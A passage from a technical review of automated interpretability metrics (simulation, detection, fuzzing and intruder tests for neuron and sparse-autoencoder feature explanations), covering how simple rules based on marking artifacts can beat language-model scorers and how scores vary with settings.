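Correlation passes when the inputs are a random sample but fails when half of them are the neuron's most activating inputs, as in OpenAI's version. The paper gives this as the reason the explanations with the highest simulation scores did so poorly in Huang and colleagues' tests.

The AUC result is relevant to image models because the paper classifies Zimmermann and colleagues' 2-AFC task as approximately AUC. AUC is the probability that an explanation ranks a random activating input above a random non-activating one, which is what the two-choice row of the earlier table measures. A participant who thinks a dog unit responds to animals in general will still choose correctly as long as the low query image has no animal in it. A high HIS therefore doesn't show that people know how broad the unit's theme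 is, and neither does a high MIS, since the program performs the same task.

Most failures occur because the neurons rarely activate. For simulated neurons that activate on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passes the Extra Labels test. For rarer neurons, the many inputs that neither fit the explanation nor activate the neuron outnumber the wrong labels and hide their effect. Sparse-autoencoder features rarely activate by design, so the choice of metric matters most for them.

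Removing and adding labels at random is artificial, but the Extra Labels results were essentially the same when the extra labels came from a real broader category. The paper also used neurons whose function is known to rank the metrics by how reliably they score correct neuron-explanation pairs above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation came first at 0.88, cosine second at 0.87, and the top-and-random version of correlation scored 0.66. Cosine, however, changes with a neuron's average activation. Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. Neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's last layer, may also be easier to explain than most.

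Newly written test sentences show whether text that fits an explanation activates the neuron, but not what else activates it. Huang and colleagues avoided this limitation by also searching existing text for activating words.

### The scores in use now

Simpler tests have largely replaced simulation. In *detection*, a language model reads an explanation and judges whether an excerpt activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the words marked in an excerpt fit the explanation. EleutherAI's software for these tests, Delphi, is the current standard according to Parkhamchuk and Payne, who tested it in a research programme in late 2025. Neuronpedia displays fuzzing scores, and according to its *eleuther_fuzz* page, the activating excerpts come from different parts of the activation range, not just the top.

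Parkhamchuk and Payne manually checked Delphi's explanations for 50 features of a Gemma 2 model and rejected 19. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the text that activates a feature even though the feature seemed to be about the model's next word. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

They then had interpretability researchers explain 27 features using every available tool, including test sentences and experiments on the model's output. These explanations averaged 67.6% over three automatic scores, compared with 83.8% for Delphi's, and had the best score for only one feature. For three features, the researchers' judgement and the detection score clearly disagreed:

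| Feature | Researchers' explanation | Its score | Delphi's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "So far", "thus far" and "to date" | 59% | 97.5% |
| 7 | Grammatical words in nonstandard uses | 30.5% | Not reported |
| 11 | The next word will relate to applications | 55% | 85.5% |

Delphi's explanation for feature 1 was "The phrase 'so far'". Any excerpt containing that phrase fits both explanations, so the longer one should score lower only on excerpts where "thus far" or "to date" appears and the feature is inactive. That is very unlikely to happen often enough to lower its score by 38 points. The scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, probably had trouble applying the longer description, as Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect. The explanation of feature 7 scored below chance, although it had worked in manual tests.

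The researchers' explanation of feature 11 describes what the feature does to the output, while detection tests only which text activates it.

The sample is small, and Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria for judging the researchers' explanations better. Even so, feature 1 is good evidence that a more complete explanation can get a much lower score.

### Finding the odd text out

One way to keep the wording from lowering the score this much is to leave out the explanation. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show a rater five short excerpts. Four activate the feature, and the rater has to find the intruder that doesn't, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Markers show which tokens are active in the four excerpts, and the intruder has markers on random tokens. All four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range,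 so accuracy can be compared between strong and weak activations.

Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves for 105 features of SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. That is high given how noisy the human scores are, since they did only 10 to 20 tasks per feature, and with 15 tasks a score of 64% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

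When the people and the model disagreed, the people usually scored higher. Paulo and Belrose take this as a good sign, since it suggests that the model isn't using complicated patterns that people can't see. Most of the mismatched features are underrated, in the terms used for image units.

An earlier version of the study, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, compared more raters on 56 features:

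| Rater | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Program comparing whole excerpts | 0.48 |

The program in the last row is close to a text version of MIS. It turns each excerpt into a list of numbers and checks whether a new activating excerpt is more similar to the activating examples than to the others. Paulo and Belrose suspect that it does poorly because it compares whole excerpts and can't interpret the markers on the active tokens. DreamSim may similarly miss small details in photographs.

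Two people also did the tasks for 40 features. Their scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Each person did only three to five tasks per feature, so these figures are rough. With 40 features, the 0.69 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5 to 0.8.

In another variation, all five excerpts activate the feature, but the intruder activates it more strongly or more weakly than the rest. If a feature had a single meaning and was either on or off, nobody could find the intruder. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among the strongest excerpts 51% of the time, so for many features the weak excerpts look different. It found a strong intruder among weak excerpts only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The strong excerpt probably looked like the clearest example of the theme, so the model chose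 one of the others.

Even when the explanation is left out, a rater can pass the test with an idea that is too broad. A rater who sees four excerpts about dogs and thinks "animals" will still find the intruder unless it is also about an animal. If the intruders were a random sample of the inactive excerpts in the earlier example, an intruder would be about an animal 4% of the time. Intruders that almost fit, such as an excerpt about cats among excerpts about dogs, would test whether the rater's idea is too broad.

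## Scores for text features that can be earned without the explanation

A simple program can pass some of the tests for text features without reading the explanation or the text.

### What a fuzzing score measures

In the SAE that van der Ben and colleagues trained for Apertus-8B, about 160 of the 65,536 features are active on each token, so the average feature is active on about one token in 400.

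Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies those rare tokens, by asking a language model whether marked tokens fit it. In a *positive* item, the feature is active somewhere in the excerpt, and marks show the tokens that activate it most. In a *negative* item, the feature is inactive throughout, and the marks are on arbitrary tokens. If the explanation is "days of the week", two items might look like this:

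| Excerpt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The shop closes early on «Tuesday» this month | Yes |
| She «left» her keys «on» the kitchen «table» | No |

Neuronpedia stores the results of many such tests. For GPT-2 small, a run usually has 20 positive items and five negative ones, so a model that always said "yes" would be right 80% of the time. A fairer measure is *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of positives judged "yes" + share of negatives judged "no")

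Always saying "yes" gives 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Counting the marks

Chen looked for rules that score well using only how the items are built. Neuronpedia's software marks the two kinds of item differently. In a positive item, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the excerpt. In every negative item, it marks n tokens, where n is the average number of active tokens per positive excerpt, including weakly active ones, rounded up to a whole number.

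In the first excerpt above, the activations might be 10 on "Tuesday", 2 on "on" and 1 on "early". Three tokens are active, but only "Tuesday" reaches the 30% threshold, so the excerpt has one mark. If the other positives are similar, n is 3, and every negative has three marks. Across 1,001 stored runs for 500 GPT-2 features, negatives averaged 3.6 marks and positives 1.9.

A rule can therefore label an item "no" if it has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. It classifies every negative correctly and misses only the roughly 6% of positives that have exactly n marks. Its balanced accuracy is 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models tested.

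This comparison favours the rule, because n comes from the positives' activations, which a language model doesn't receive. Chen also tried rules that use only the marks:

| Scorer | GPT-2 (1,001 runs) | Gemma 2 (27 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| "No" if the item has n marks | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| "Yes" if the item has fewer marks than the highest count in the run | 0.905 | 0.837 |
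| "Yes" if the marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| "Yes" if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.552 |

The highest-count rule fails when some positive has more than n marks, because it then accepts all the negatives. It also compares all 25 items, whereas the software shows the language model only five at a time. The span rule needs just one item. It works on GPT-2 because a positive's marks are often on one token or on neighbouring ones, while a negative's marks are scattered.

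Chen found the highest-count and span rules after seeing the first results, so they may fit those runs by luck. But in a preregistered test on 500 new GPT-2 features, the two rules scored 0.902 and 0.913, against 0.844 for the language models. For Gemma 2, the result without n is unresolved, because the 27 runs cover only 12 features and the 95% interval for the highest-count rule's advantage (−0.134 to 0.171) includes zero.

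Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks. The software version that Neuronpedia now lists gives the same marks as the reconstruction for all 50,699 items examined, and it reproduces the stored order of the items, which depends on n. Neuronpedia may not have used this version for the stored runs, but the matching order makes a different n unlikely. The centre rule depends more on the software's details, because the software uses the same random seed every time and almost never marks the centre of a negative. With random positions, the rule's score falls to 0.880.

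Delphi has a similar flaw. In 32-token excerpts, it marks the same position in every negative, but only 4.3% of positives have a mark there. Checking only that position gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978 on items that Chen built by following Delphi's code.

### Where the activation peaks

Simulation has no marks to count, but the way researchers cut the excerpts can reveal where the activation peaks. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones, the peak is on the ninth token, which is the middle one. A rule that predicts 1 for that token and 0 for all others has an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

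Suppose an idealised feature has an activation of 1 on the centre token of 20 excerpts and 0 on their other tokens, and is zero throughout five more excerpts. The centre rule then has a correlation of 0.89, and it is wrong only on the centre tokens of those five excerpts. The real correlation is lower mainly because activations vary in strength and neighbouring tokens are often active too.

In the Gemma runs, the excerpts are 127 tokens long and the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule's correlation is only 0.003.

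### What a predictor can score by ranking whole excerpts

OpenAI's test sets for GPT-2 XL neurons mix top-activating excerpts with random ones. A predictor can therefore get a positive correlation by giving every token in the top excerpts a high value and every token in the random ones a low value, without distinguishing between tokens within an excerpt.

There is a limit to how well this can work. Let a be the activation of a token, ā_s the average in its excerpt s, and ā the average over all excerpts. The predictor gives every token in excerpt s the same value p_s, and its overall average is p̄. The numerator of the correlation is the sum over all tokens of

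(a − ā)(p_s − p̄)

The first bracket equals (a − ā_s) + (ā_s − ā). Within an excerpt, the differences a − ā_s add up to zero and p_s doesn't change, so they contribute nothing. If excerpt s has n_s tokens, this leaves

numerator = Σ n_s (ā_s − ā)(p_s − p̄)

Now define three sums of squares:

B = Σ n_s (ā_s − ā)², the variation between excerpts

T = the sum of (a − ā)² over all tokens, the total variation

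P = Σ n_s (p_s − p̄)², the variation in the predictions

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the numerator is at most √(B × P). The denominator of the correlation is √(T × P), so

correlation ≤ √(B/T)

A predictor reaches this limit if it gives every token in an excerpt that excerpt's true average activation. For example, if one excerpt has activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and another has 0, 0, 0, 0, B is 8 and T is 56, so the limit is 0.38.

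For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, the limit averages 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. The limit is only a benchmark, because no real simulator has the true averages. But OpenAI's files list the five top excerpts first, an order GPT-4 didn't see. Predicting 1 for those five excerpts and 0 for the rest gives 0.227.

An explanation can deserve credit for separating excerpts, since a good one should identify which texts activate a neuron. But the overall correlation combines this with the harder task of finding the right token. Chen compared GPT-4 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, which was 0.037 higher than GPT-4. Differences between excerpts accounted for 0.027 of that lead, and differences within excerpts accounted for 0.010. Jev had no detectable lead by rank correlation.

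### Whether language models use the cues

A language model can fail to use a cue that would have raised its score. To find out whether the stored scorers used the marks, Chen compared, in the same run, how often they accepted positive items with and without a particular cue.

Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted positives 24 percentage points less often when they had no mark in the centre. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 4 points, which could be due to chance. Features that peak away from the centre may be harder to judge, but both models were given the same items, so this is unlikely to explain all of Gemini's difference. Neither model rejected positives more often when they had n marks, so there is no sign that either used the most effective rule.

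Removing the cues is a more direct test. Chen gave each negative item the marks of a positive item of the same length. If positives and negatives have the same distribution of marks, any rule based only on marks will classify the same share of each as positive, so its balanced accuracy must be 0.5. The counting rule fell to 0.499 and the centre rule to 0.494. In Chen's rerun, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.861 on the original items and only 0.001 lower on the altered ones, so the marks weren't what kept this model's score high.

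The result doesn't prove that Llama needed the explanation. If four of the five items in a prompt had city names marked and the fifth had "of" and "had" marked, a model could spot the odd one out without the explanation. Testing the same items with the wrong explanation could rule this out.

Chen also didn't show that published rankings are wrong. Paulo and colleagues had reported a fuzzing score 0.03 higher for the larger of two Gemma SAEs. Giving the negatives matched marks changed the gap between the two in Llama's scores by only 0.004. However, Llama's scores were already higher for the smaller SAE before this change, so the test couldn't confirm the published ranking either.

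Chen ranked 49 features by Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts and again by its scores on ordinary text. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts also correlated with the centre rule's scores, at 0.51, but this was too weak to meet the preregistered criterion for harm. The test also found no harm in any of 200 trials in which Chen added a centre cue. But the cue raised the scores without changing the ranking much, so it is unclear whether the test could detect a real change in ranking.

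### Real and shuffled explanations

The best evidence that a scorer uses the explanation is a large drop in its score when the explanation is replaced with another feature's, called a *shuffled explanation*. For this control, Chen cut new 64-token excerpts from web pages, with the peak at a random position. Each of the 49 features had about five activating excerpts and five random ones. The centre rule's average correlation on these excerpts was 0.003.

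| Simulator | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Jev did better with the real explanation for 46 of the 49 features. Most of its score came from finding the right tokens within excerpts, so it wasn't just separating activating text from random text. Jev's developer hasn't published its design, but Llama, an open model, also passed the control.

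Jev scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's own excerpts and 0.331 on excerpts without the centre cue, but the missing cue doesn't appear to explain the drop. A further experiment varied the position of the peak and the length of the excerpt separately. Shortening excerpts from 64 to 17 tokens raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring them on the peak lowered it by 0.006. Scores on short and long excerpts therefore can't be compared directly, even without a position cue.

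A shuffled control also helps because a scorer can learn regularities that nobody thought to write down as a rule. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's excerpts to predict which tokens activate a feature. On new features, it scored 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438 when trained without them, so most of its success didn't require an explanation. On the web excerpts, the score of the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

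Recomputing activations on new text can introduce another error. Text given to the GPT-2 SAE should start with a special marker. When Chen left it out, the first token of an excerpt accounted for a median of 84% of all feature activation, and the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.98 when the marker was included. Top exemplars chosen without the marker could therefore reflect which word came first.

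### How settings change the scores

Even without such cues, a score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the scores changed with each of the four settings they varied, using an *intraclass correlation*:

intraclass correlation = variance between features/(variance between features + variance within features)

It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the setting changes, and close to 0 if the differences between features are no larger than expected from the variation within them. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

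| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Selection of top excerpts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording only | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in two selections from the same text collection and found that the overlap was close to chance. With about 240 features, two random lists of ten would share fewer than one feature on average. A different collection may reveal a real difference in what a feature does, but a different selection from the same collection shouldn't matter much. Rewording the explanations changed the top ten much less. For simulation and detection on Apertus-8B, about nine of the ten features stayed the same.

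Some of the instability may come from how this study calculated its scores. Pythia's average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 across five selections of top excerpts. If chance affected each feature separately, averages over so many features should agree to within about 0.06. Something must have changed for most features at once, and the paper doesn't identify it. The printed prompt also has the model give one number per text, although the paper describes simulation as predicting each token. If the software followed the prompt, each correlation may be calculated from only a few values, which would make it very noisy.

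The poor result for fuzzing is also hard to generalise. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing scores depend on wording instead of meaning, because their intraclass correlation was low even when only the wording changed. But the average fuzzing scores for Pythia were between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above chance. When nearly all features score about the same, a little noise is enough to make the intraclass correlation low. The language models in Neuronpedia's runs did far better, so their scores may be more stable.

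In van der Ben and colleagues' study, the selection of excerpts accounted for about half of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores that came from the settings and the SAE design (50% in the appendix, 59% in the main text), while the choice between three SAE designs accounted for 2%. A small difference between two SAEs therefore means little if each has been tested with only one selection of excerpts. The researchers recommend repeating the evaluation with several selections and reporting how much the scores and the top features change.

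However, repetition wouldn't expose the cues that Chen found. If every selection puts more marks on the negatives, the scores can be stable and still be a poor measure of the explanation.

### Averages that hide the dominant features

An SAE's average score usually gives every feature the same weight, though some features contribute much more to the layer than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* defines a feature's *dominance* on a token as its share of the total activation:

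dominance of feature i = activation of feature i/sum of all features' activations

If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1 on a token and the rest are zero, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance is this share averaged over many tokens. In SAEs with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active ones account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each token, and in some SAEs over 30%.

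The study tested more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. A language model read each feature's explanation and ranked three excerpts by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. The most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8%, and the other three-quarters averaged 64.1%.

The difference is highly statistically significant over so many SAEs, but it is small. If the most dominant quarter supplied 80% of all activation, weighting the scores by activation would lower the average from 63.5% to 62.3%. The pattern also depends on the type of SAE. For BatchTopK, a common design, accuracy rose steadily from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. For Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, the most dominant quarter scored slightly higher than the rest.

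Dominant features tend to be active more often, which might make their excerpts harder to rank. When the study compared features that were active about equally often, a gap of about 2 points remained. The evidence from larger models is weaker. Dominant features scored lower in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, but in 42% to 50% of the SAEs for three Qwen3 models, about as expected if dominance made no difference.

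A yes-or-no test such as fuzzing may miss this kind of gap because it doesn't measure how strongly a feature responds. In two SAEs where dominant features did 9.5 and 11.8 points worse at ranking, a test with marked tokens showed almost no difference. Those SAEs were chosen because they had a gap, so we can't use them to estimate how often such a test misses one.

The study used 80 artificial features whose correct explanations were known. It paired each correct explanation with one that swapped which texts activate the feature strongly and which activate it moderately. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, while the yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22. Both explanations identify the same texts as activating the feature, so yes-or-no answers do little to distinguish them.

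### Where human ratings exist

None of these three studies asked people to rate the features. Language models wrote the explanations and did the scoring, and a language model also carried out the "blinded audit" of feature pairs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. The studies can show that a score is unstable or easy to earn, but not whether it rates a particular feature higher or lower than people would.

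The human ratings of SAE text features described earlier cover far fewer units than IMI. Paulo and Belrose rated 105 features without explanations, and Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the explanations of 50 features.

To identify overrated and underrated text features, researchers would need people to judge the same fuzzing items as the language model. Some participants should receive the real explanation and others a shuffled one. The positive and negative items should have the same number of marks, because people can also use the count to tell them apart.
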